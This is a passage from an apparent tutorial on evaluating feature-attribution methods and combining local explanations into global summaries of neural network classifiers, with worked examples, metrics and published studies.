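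Completeness is one of several axioms that researchers use to compare methods. Sensitivity requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. The plain gradient breaks this axiom in the saturation example. Symmetry requires equal scores for features that play the same role. Linearity requires that, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. But Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all of these axioms, and the product example shows that satisfying them isn't enough to predict the effect of removing a feature.

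### Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can change the scores completely. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the first feature a score of 0, because its value equals the baseline, and the second a score of 1. For the same reason, Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, even if the network recognises a black cat by its fur.

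Sarpong and Commey list other common baselines, including the average input, random training examples and a blurred copy of the image. None is correct for every purpose, because each compares the input with something different. For example, explaining why an image's logit differs from that of a black image is not the same as explaining why it differs from that of a typical photograph.

Shapley values also require a decision about how to fill in absent features. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but the two features are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. At the input (1, 1), the output is 0.5 above average. Drawing the absent features at random, without regard to those still present, gives $x_1$ the whole 0.5. Drawing them from cases that match the features still present gives each feature 0.25, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The first method describes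 the model better, since the model never uses $x_2$, but it requires running the model on inputs like (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that judging heat maps by how sensible they look, as researchers had largely done for some years, could be misleading. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputed the heat maps at each stage. If a method explains what the network has learned, its map should change greatly once the learned weights are gone.

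The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's layers. The Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed, even with every layer randomised. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both multiply by the input, so the outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after many layers had been randomised. However, the pattern of positive and negative scores in those maps was lost almost as soon as randomisation began.

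In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks could only guess on new images. The gradient maps again differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had recognised it.

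Later work weakened the conclusion that a method failing this test ignores the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that many test images show a single object in the middle. A correct map for a trained network highlights that object, but a correct map for a random network may too. They therefore built each image from two photographs, one from each of two groups of objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. In their examples, Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for this network and both halves of the image for a random one, so it passed the test.

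*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that noisy explanations also do well on the test. A method that drew random dots would get an excellent result, because two random pictures don't resemble each other. Randomising only the last layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass can't affect the output before or after the randomisation, so a faithful explanation should give it a score near zero both times.

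Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that blurs patches of the image and measures the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than three gradient methods under randomisation but clearly better under blurring. LRP passes the output score back through the network according to fixed rules.

None of these critics dispute that an explanation should depend on the network. The test is still useful for catching methods whose explanations don't, but it shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it in this limited way, as one diagnostic among several.

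### Deleting features and retraining

A more direct test deletes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the output falls. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. But deletion can produce an input unlike anything in the network's training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone.

In He and colleagues' code-checking network, deleting the 20% of words that the gradient ranked highest lowered the prediction score by 72.33%, and deleting the top 20% according to Integrated Gradients lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it even more, by 88.13%. The random deletions weren't based on any explanation, so a large part of these drops probably came from damage to the input. Deletion tests should therefore include random deletions of the same size for comparison.

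Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) note in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that a blanked-out patch may still influence the network through its shape and position. For example, a black patch shaped like a ship still shows the network a ship's outline.

He and colleagues tried to test explanations without using damaged inputs. They gradually taught a network to respond to a small trigger pattern stamped on its inputs and saved copies of the network along the way. As the network learned, a faithful explanation should have placed more and more of its top scores on the trigger. In one example, the correlation between the network's learning and the explanation's coverage of the trigger was 0.979 for the gradient and 0.607 for LIME. This test assumes that the network learns the trigger pattern itself, not something else that accompanies it.

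Hooker and colleagues introduced another test in 2019, called ROAR for "remove and retrain". They removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has learned from images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy should mean that the removed pixels held useful information. By this test, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than random choice at finding useful pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did better.

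However, ROAR tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. Suppose the data contain two identical copies of a feature and the original network uses only the first. A faithful explanation marks the first copy. A network retrained without that copy learns to use the second and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation appears worthless. ROAR shows whether the marked features contain information that the other features lack, which isn't quite the same as whether the original network used them.

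Results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and single-feature removal on 32 datasets. Explanation quality seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the data and the distribution of the features, and it did not consistently follow how well the models predicted.

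### Images with a known answer

Explanations are easier to test when researchers know in advance which parts of an image could matter, and combining several photographs in a grid can provide this knowledge. Rao and colleagues used two-by-two grids of images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. For a class that appears in one cell, they measured the share of the map's positive scores that fell inside that cell. A perfect map would have a share of 1, and a map that spread its scores evenly would have 0.25.

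This version is flawed when two cells contain similar things. If one cell shows one breed of dog and another cell a different breed, the network may use features of the second dog when it scores the first breed. A map that marks both dogs would then be right, but the test would count it as wrong.

Rao and colleagues therefore changed the network so that each cell passed through it separately and had its own final layers. For example, only the top-left photograph could then affect the top-left logit. They put another image of the same class in the bottom-right cell, where a faithful method should give it no score.

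Grad-CAM marked both images. It computes only one weight per channel, averaged over all positions, so it can't distinguish a useful occurrence of a pattern from a disconnected one. The gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, were nearly perfect on this test because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero, but they could still rank the connected pixels wrongly.

When Rao and colleagues applied the same gradient methods to the input image on ordinary grids, the maps were noisy, and positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but it normally works at the last convolutional layer, and Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did about as well when applied there. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from having less of the network to explain. Heavily blurring the Integrated Gradients map also helped,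 and on one network the blurred map beat Grad-CAM while still explaining every layer.

LRP did well on the ordinary grids at every layer, but only with carefully chosen rules. It can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, so a result for one version of a network may not hold for another.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, is a set of computer-drawn birds for testing explanations part by part. The birds are built from interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. A researcher can draw the same bird without one part, such as its beak, leaving no hole or black patch, and measure how much the logit changes. The researcher can then add up an explanation's scores over each part and check whether they rank the parts in the order of their real effects. Hesse and colleagues applied such tests to 24 combinations of networks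 and explanation methods. The results are much clearer than for photographs, but networks trained on drawn birds may use simpler features than networks trained on real ones.

### When the criteria disagree

Even with realistic removals, someone has to decide what counts as success. Three common criteria are infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Infidelity compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

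$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $s$ is the output under study, $\phi$ is the list of scores, and $I$ is a random change to the input. If we code each feature as 1 when present and 0 when absent, $I$ marks the removed features and $\phi^\top I$ is the sum of their scores. Lower infidelity is better.

The other two criteria need only a selected set of features $R$, such as the two with the highest scores. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only $R$ remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when $R$ is removed, so higher is better.

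Infidelity depends on which removals the tester chooses, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two explanations of the same model. In the product example, with the features coded as present or absent, removing one feature at a time gives an infidelity of 0 for the scores 2 and 2, and 1 for the scores 1 and 1. Removing both features together gives 4 for the scores 2 and 2, and 0 for the scores 1 and 1.

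To prove that such criteria can contradict one another, Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four features and an output of 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. With only two features left, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. They compare three explanations:

| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
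|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but it comes last on both of the other criteria. The other two explanations rank differently on those criteria, because keeping only features 2 and 3 preserves more of the output, while removing features 3 and 4 reduces it more. All of these measurements of the model are correct, so a better measuring procedure would not remove the conflict.

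*DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for scores that are best on ten metrics at once. Its proof assumes that some set of scores tracks the effects of removal as closely as possible for every choice of features to remove. The product example has no such scores. Removing feature 1 lowers the output by 2, and removing both features also lowers it by 2, so matching these two removals perfectly requires a score of zero for feature 2. By the same reasoning, feature 1 needs a score of zero, but two zeros cannot account for a drop of 2. Guo and colleagues trained a network whose explanations scored better overall than existing methods on 12 tasks, but someone still has to choose between metrics when they conflict.

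### How a purpose narrows the choice

Shanklin and colleagues use US credit refusals to show how an explanation's purpose can help with that choice. Under the official interpretation of the rules, a lender's stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor affected the result, and the rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance on applying the rules to complex algorithms, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

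Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant. It then divides the difference in their scores among the factors and reports the factors with the largest shares.

The choice of reference applicant, who serves as the baseline, depends partly on the purpose of the notice. The notice should explain why the lender refused this person rather than approved them, and help them qualify next time. Both aims favor a reference close to the approval threshold. Wells Fargo's procedure allows this, but its published illustration used a very strong applicant, at the favorable 75th percentile for every feature. Compared with such a person, an applicant may seem to fall short on factors that were already good enough.

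The purpose of an explanation doesn't fully determine how it should treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

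Ranking factors by what happens when each one changes would fix this case but could fail when either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero and the notice might mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender who uses Shapley values has to justify the equal split, because completeness alone doesn't show that the split suits the notice.

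### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

The refused applicant may ask something simpler, such as whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, cannot reliably answer such questions for every model in a sufficiently flexible class.

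Under completeness, a feature can get a positive score whether raising it would increase or decrease the output. Suppose a model $f$ has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(x) = x$, the score is 1. The score is also 1 if $f(x)$ equals $3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $2 - x$ after that. But raising the feature slightly from 1 increases the output of the first model and lowers the output of the second.

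The theorem extends this to many features. A user who sees only the scores must decide which of two ways the output depends on feature $j$ within some range around the input. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the baseline puts some weight on values of the feature outside that range. They also assume that the class of models includes models that behave in either way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it, which holds for ReLU networks of reasonable size.

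Under these conditions, for any behavior inside the range and any score you like, some model in the class has both. The user's decision rule therefore satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where specificity is the rule's worst rate of correct answers over all models with the first behavior, and sensitivity is its worst rate over all models with the second. Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee anything better.

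This theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't show that SHAP fails on every trained network, and if the model is known to be linear, the scores are perfectly informative. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, both of which satisfy completeness and linearity. It doesn't show that attribution methods cannot satisfy a set of reasonable axioms, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it.

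To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests used individual pixels, and the methods might do better on larger patches, which are closer to what people usually want to know about.

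The gradient has an advantage for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend stating the question precisely and testing it directly on the model. For example, to find out whether a higher income would help, one can change the income and run the model again.

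This can take many runs. For example, one could test whether an X-ray classifier responds to a ten-pixel watermark by making many random changes to those pixels. If the output can change only gradually as the pixels change, any sizeable effect must cover more than a tiny range of pixel values, so random trials will eventually find it. For one such model, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an output change of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, so this approach suits narrow questions better than a search through a whole photograph.

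### A short test procedure

Suppose a heat map suggests that a network labelled a photograph "ship" mainly because of the water. A developer could test it as follows.

1. Write down what the heat map should predict. For example, replacing the water should lower the "ship" logit by about 3, or the water alone should be enough to keep the label. These predictions need different tests.
2. Choose a realistic replacement, such as sand or a dry dock, and try at least two, in case the result depends on the replacement.
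3. Compute the map with a baseline that fits the question, and record the predicted changes before running the network on any altered image.
4. Replace the water alone, the ship alone, and both together. Large errors on the joint change suggest that the two work in combination, so separate scores may mislead.
5. Replace random regions of the same size. If they lower the logit as much as replacing the water does, the test hasn't shown that the water matters.
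6. Recompute the map after randomising all the network's weights. If it looks the same, discard the method.
7. If the predictions fail, report the measured effects of the replacements instead of the heat map.

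## Combining many local explanations into a global one

A developer who has tested the heat map for one ship photograph still doesn't know how the classifier treats ships in general. The developer can explain several hundred ship photographs and combine the results by averaging the scores, picking a few cases for a person to read, or sorting the explanations into groups. Errors in the local explanations carry over into the summary, and the combining step can add errors even when every local explanation is correct.

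### What averaging loses

The usual way to summarise SHAP scores is to average their absolute values for each feature and rank the features by the result. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out that this ranking shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the output.

Two models that behave quite differently can even have identical averages. Suppose two features are each −1 or +1, with all four inputs equally likely. Model A has the logit $4x_1x_2$ and model B has the logit $2x_1 + 2x_2$. If we fill in absent features at random, Shapley values split model A's logit equally between the two features, as in the earlier product example, and give each feature its own term in model B.

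| Input | Logit of A | Scores in A | Logit of B | Scores in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2, 2 | 4 | 2, 2 |
| (1, −1) | −4 | −2, −2 | 0 | 2, −2 |
| (−1, 1) | −4 | −2, −2 | 0 | −2, 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 4 | 2, 2 | −4 | −2, −2 |

Every score has an absolute value of 2, so both features have a mean absolute score of 2 in both models. The signed scores average to zero for both features in both models, so those averages don't distinguish the models either. Yet the models put the input (−1, −1) in opposite classes. The scores in every row add up to the logit, so the local explanations satisfy completeness, and the information is lost only in the averaging.

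Kim and colleagues suggest ranking the most important features by mean absolute SHAP score, then fitting a linear model of those features to the original model's output. Their table reports the ranking along with the linear model's coefficients and R², the share of the variation in the output that the linear model reproduces. For model B, both coefficients are positive and R² is 1, while for model A, both coefficients and R² are 0. An analyst would learn that a linear model of these features cannot summarize A, but not what A computes.

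One can also report how much a feature's effect varies between inputs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures this as the variance of the local effects around their average. In model B, raising $x_1$ from −1 to +1 always adds 4 to the logit. In model A, it adds 8 when $x_2$ is 1 and subtracts 8 when $x_2$ is −1, so the average effect is 0 and the standard deviation is 8. A spread this large is a reason not to rely on the average.

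*GRANITE* (2026) splits the inputs into regions where features interact as little as possible. Splitting model A on $x_2$ gives two simple models, $4x_1$ and $-4x_1$, each with a clear direction. This works well when a single feature marks the boundary. In photographs, a split on any one pixel is unlikely to separate anything useful.

### Averaged scores inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested what averaging does to explanations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Their features were the dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and computed SHAP scores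 for the probe.

To check the scores, they set one feature at a time to zero inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. For each of 100 sentences, they compared the measured changes with the sentence's own scores (local) and with the signed average of the scores over 2,000 sentences (global). The table gives the average rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement. Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with a linear probe and a small neural network.

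| Features compared | Effect predicted | Local, linear | Global, linear | Local, neural | Global, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Size | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.35 | −0.22 |
| All candidates | Direction | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Active only | Size | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Active only | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

When all features were included, the local scores predicted the size of an effect much better than the global scores did, largely because local scores reflect which features are active. Many features that matter on average are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Among active features alone, the difference was not statistically significant for the linear probe, and the global scores were clearly better for the neural probe.

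The local scores still predicted direction better, and Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. However, correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 are weak, and the way they computed the average explains part of the result. For the linear probe, a feature's average signed score equals its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples came from the same collection of reviews, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. This would explain a correlation near zero, but not one as low as −0.31.

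In a related test that increased features instead of removing them, the weights of the linear probe, another global explanation, predicted direction with a correlation of 0.41, compared with −0.05 for the averaged SHAP scores. A global explanation can therefore summarise direction, but a signed average does it poorly. All of these results come from one layer of one small model on one task.

### Picking representative cases

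Instead of averaging, one can show people a few complete local explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, also proposed a way to choose them, called SP-LIME. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read. SP-LIME then explains every input in a dataset with LIME and records the absolute weight $W_{ij}$ of each feature $j$ for each input $i$. The importance of a feature and the coverage of a set $V$ of chosen inputs are

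$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j\,:\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V} I_j.$$

Coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. Finding the best set of inputs is NP-hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the input that raises coverage most. The resulting set always has at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose LIME explains four film reviews and gives every word it uses a weight of 1. The explanations of reviews 1 and 2 contain "dull" and "plot", the explanation of review 3 contains only "dull", and the explanation of review 4 contains only "acting". The importance of "dull" is √3, or about 1.73, that of "plot" is about 1.41, and that of "acting" is 1. SP-LIME picks review 1 or 2 first, which gives a coverage of 3.15. It picks review 4 next, because the other remaining explanations contain no new words.

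Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94.0% of test posts but on only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. It had learned patterns specific to the newsgroups, such as the header word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. A second classifier, trained on cleaned data, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

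People without expertise in machine learning then read explanations from both classifiers, for at most six posts, and guessed which would do better in the real world. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), 75% guessed correctly when the posts were chosen at random, and considerably more did when SP-LIME chose them. The experiment shows that well-chosen cases help people notice a feature they would recognise as bad, but it doesn't show that those cases describe the classifier's behavior on the remaining posts.

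SP-LIME also ignores the signs of the scores. In model A above, every input has absolute scores of 2 and 2, so the first pick covers both features and a second adds no coverage. Someone who reads only the explanation of (1, 1), with scores of +2 and +2, would probably guess that (−1, −1) has a low logit, but both inputs have a logit of 4.

Images raise two more problems. LIME has to explain every input before SP-LIME can choose any. In 2016, LIME took about ten minutes per prediction on a large image network, so 1,000 photographs would have taken about a week. SP-LIME also needs features that recur across inputs. The word "dull" is the same feature in every review, but a patch of pixels in one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as color and left the problem to later work.

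### Sorting explanations into groups

A few selected cases don't show how common each kind is. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with GAM, a four-step method that groups local explanations and reports the size of each group.

1. Take the absolute value of each feature's score and divide by the total, so that the scores for each input add up to 1.
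2. Measure how much each pair of explanations differs in its ranking of the features. Disagreements about features with high scores count for more.
3. Divide the explanations into $K$ groups around $K$ central examples, so that each explanation is as close as possible to the central example of its group.
4. Report each central example with the size of its group.

The user can choose $K$ or try several values and keep the one that separates the groups most clearly.

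Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data in which only feature A predicted the class for half of the inputs and only feature B for the other half. They trained a small network, explained 2,000 of its predictions with LIME, and grouped the explanations with GAM. One group had 953 inputs and a score of 0.93 for feature A, and the other had 1,047 inputs and a score of 0.95 for feature B. If these scores are typical of their groups, the overall average is about 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B. A reader who saw only that average would think the network weighs both features about equally for every input.

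But the groups depend on the local method. When Ibrahim and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on the same task, the groups had 610 and 1,390 inputs. These sizes changed greatly with the choice of baseline, and the data had no natural baseline.

On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, three local methods led to similar groups, with odor as the most important feature each time. The results also resembled the feature ranking of a separately trained tree-based model. Ibrahim and colleagues took this as support for GAM, but noted that two equally accurate models can learn different things. Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's study, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another for the neural probe, but agreed poorly with the measured effects.

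GAM discards signs in its first step, so models A and B would each produce a single group with scores of 0.5 and 0.5, which is as uninformative as the average.

### The horse classifier and the source tag

For photographs, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) group whole heat maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heat map for every image of a class, then shrinks the maps to the same small size. It links each map to the maps most like it and looks for groups with many internal links and few links to other groups.

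The eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from these links, suggest how many groups there are. If the maps form $k$ completely separate groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero. In practice, if a few eigenvalues are close to zero and the next is clearly larger, the number of near-zero eigenvalues suggests how many fairly distinct groups there are. A person then works out what the images in each group have in common.

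Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses in test images very well. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in a corner, and the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider.

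Altering the images confirmed the difference. Cutting out the tag substantially weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

People had first noticed the tag by looking at individual heat maps. SpRAy then found it without prior information about what to look for, and showed it alongside the classifier's other strategies for the class. The horse images fell into four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other parts of the scene. In the other two, one of upright photographs and one of wide ones, it used the tag. These two groups probably reflect a single strategy, which SpRAy split because the tag sits in a different place in each format.

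Using SpRAy, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the deep network had learned to use padding at the edges of photographs as a sign of an aeroplane. The network accepts only square images, so software had padded the photographs, and the padding in aeroplane photographs was mostly plain blue. They had missed the network's reliance on padding when they inspected heat maps by hand for all 20 classes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

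*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later made SpRAy easier to use by plotting the maps on a plane so that people can look for groups by eye. SpRAy can also use attributions for a deeper layer instead of the pixel maps, which helps when two cues occupy the same place, such as an object's texture and its color. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy struggles when the features are complex or one of the groups is very small. It may therefore miss a shortcut that the classifier uses on only a few images in the sample.

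### Rules made from parts of an object

A person still has to describe what a group of heat maps shows. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) presents a method that automatically produces descriptions such as "head, wing and beak", using a small set of images on which people have labelled the parts.

Their method divides an image into patches and searches for minimal sufficient reasons, in a weaker sense than the strict one discussed earlier. Each reason is a set of patches that keeps the score for the correct class above 90% of its original value when the method blurs the rest of the image.

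The method then names each patch by finding a labelled image that looks similar, matching the patches to it using a neural network's activations, and copying the part labels across. On average over 158 categories, 84.28% of the labels were correct. If errors were independent, all three labels in a set of three patches would be correct about 60% of the time.

Each set of patches then becomes a rule, such as "the head, wing and beak are enough". The method picks the rule that applies to the most images of the class, then the rule that applies to the most of the remaining images, and so on. The resulting list is the global explanation of the class.

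Rathore and Tadepalli built the lists from 70% of the images and measured how many of the other 30% the lists covered, which is a better test than reusing the same images. They also tried rules about the positions of parts. In their illustration, a rule that requires just the head and body might cover 19% of the images, while "the head is above the body" might cover 54%, because the second rule also applies when the sufficient set includes other parts. Position rules covered more images than part rules on collections of bird and car photographs, but not on ImageNet.

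A rule with high coverage can still be a poor explanation of a class. Rathore and Tadepalli warn that the same explanation may hold for several classes. If "the head is above the body" covers most images of one bird species, it may also cover most images of another, and then it can't explain how the network tells them apart. Vaguer rules generally cover more images, so selecting rules by coverage alone favors vague ones.

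*GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids overly broad rules by checking each rule against nodes it should not match. It explains networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts in a payment system. The method picks representative nodes, and for each one a language model writes a rule that should be true of similar nodes and false of the rest. A rule that was true of every account would fail this check. The language model revises each rule until it is accurate enough on nodes set aside for checking, or until it reaches a limit on attempts. Joining the rules for a class with "or" gives the global explanation.

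### A global score that tests only the local pieces

A published "global faithfulness" score may not test the global explanation. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series, such as heartbeat recordings. For each series, it makes many altered copies, counts the rises, falls, peaks and troughs in each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from these counts.

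L2GTX merges similar events from different recordings and chooses representative recordings much as SP-LIME does. It then describes each class by the average timing and size of its important events. A summary might be that the classifier recognises Robusta coffee by high peaks in a certain part of its spectrum.

Mekonnen and colleagues define global faithfulness as

$$\text{GF}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} F(x_i),$$

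where $S$ is the set of chosen recordings and $F(x_i)$ is the R² of the linear model fitted around recording $x_i$. For one network that classified heartbeats, the score was 0.784, 0.788, 0.780 and 0.792 as they merged more and more events. They conclude that merging makes the summary shorter without making it less faithful.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the merged events and class descriptions don't appear in the formula. Merging can affect the score only by changing which recordings L2GTX chooses. If somebody swapped the descriptions of normal and abnormal heartbeats, the score would be the same, so it provides no evidence that the summaries are right, though they may be. The score measures how well the local models fit, and even that varied from about 0.50 to 0.83 across datasets and networks.

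One could test the summary directly by taking new Robusta samples and flattening the peaks listed in it. If the summary is faithful, the coffee classifier's "Robusta" logit should fall more than it does after flattening other peaks of similar size.

### Testing a summary on new inputs

*EMMM, Explain Me My Model!* (2025) includes a test of this kind for a classifier that detects machine-written text in conversations. It ranks phrases by importance, either over all the training data or separately for each type of turn, such as a question or a request. It then deletes the highest-ranked phrases from individual texts and measures the effect on the classifier's output. Deleting the phrases ranked highest for each turn type had a larger effect than deleting those ranked highest overall, for every dataset and class tested. This is direct evidence that grouping by turn type preserved information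 that the overall ranking lost.

The developer with the ship classifier could do something similar. Suppose SpRAy finds two groups of ship photographs, one where the heat maps highlight the water and one where they highlight the hull. The developer records the average score for the water in each group, say 3 and 0.5. For each new photograph, they then find the group it belongs to, replace the water, and check whether the logit falls by about that group's average, with the same precautions as when testing a single heat map.

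It helps to compare the errors with those of two other predictions, one using the overall average for every photograph and the other using each new photograph's own heat map. If the groups don't predict better than the overall average, sorting the photographs achieved nothing. If the individual heat maps predict much better than the groups, the summary has lost information that matters. If the individual heat maps also predict badly, the problem lies in the local explanations, and combining them differently won't fix it.

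GAM and SpRAy group photographs by their explanations, so the developer must compute a heat map for a new photograph before they know which part of the summary applies to it. The summary is easier to use if people can recognise the groups by looking at the photographs, for example as ships at sea and ships in dry dock. The developer should then check that sorting the photographs by these descriptions gives the same groups as the heat maps.

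Repeating the analysis on different samples can show that a summary is unreliable because it changes each time. Kim and colleagues refit their linear model on resampled data to see whether the coefficients stay the same. But a stable summary can still mislead. For example, model A's mean absolute scores are both 2 in every possible sample.

The test photographs must also include rare cases. If 1% of ship photographs contain a logo that the classifier uses as a shortcut, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. With 300 photographs, the chance is still about 5%. A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can save effort by collecting photographs that contain it, or by pasting it onto photographs of other things, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag and the Ferrari.

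## Describing a class through concepts inside the network

A heat map shows where the evidence in a photograph lies, but not what the network detected there. The developer can also explain a class by looking for concepts inside the network. A concept is a pattern that a person can recognise, such as water or a mast, tied to a unit or a direction in a layer's activations. A unit is a single neuron or, in an image network, a single channel. If the developer knew how each concept affects the "ship" logit, they could describe the whole class in a few words.

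### Images that maximise a unit

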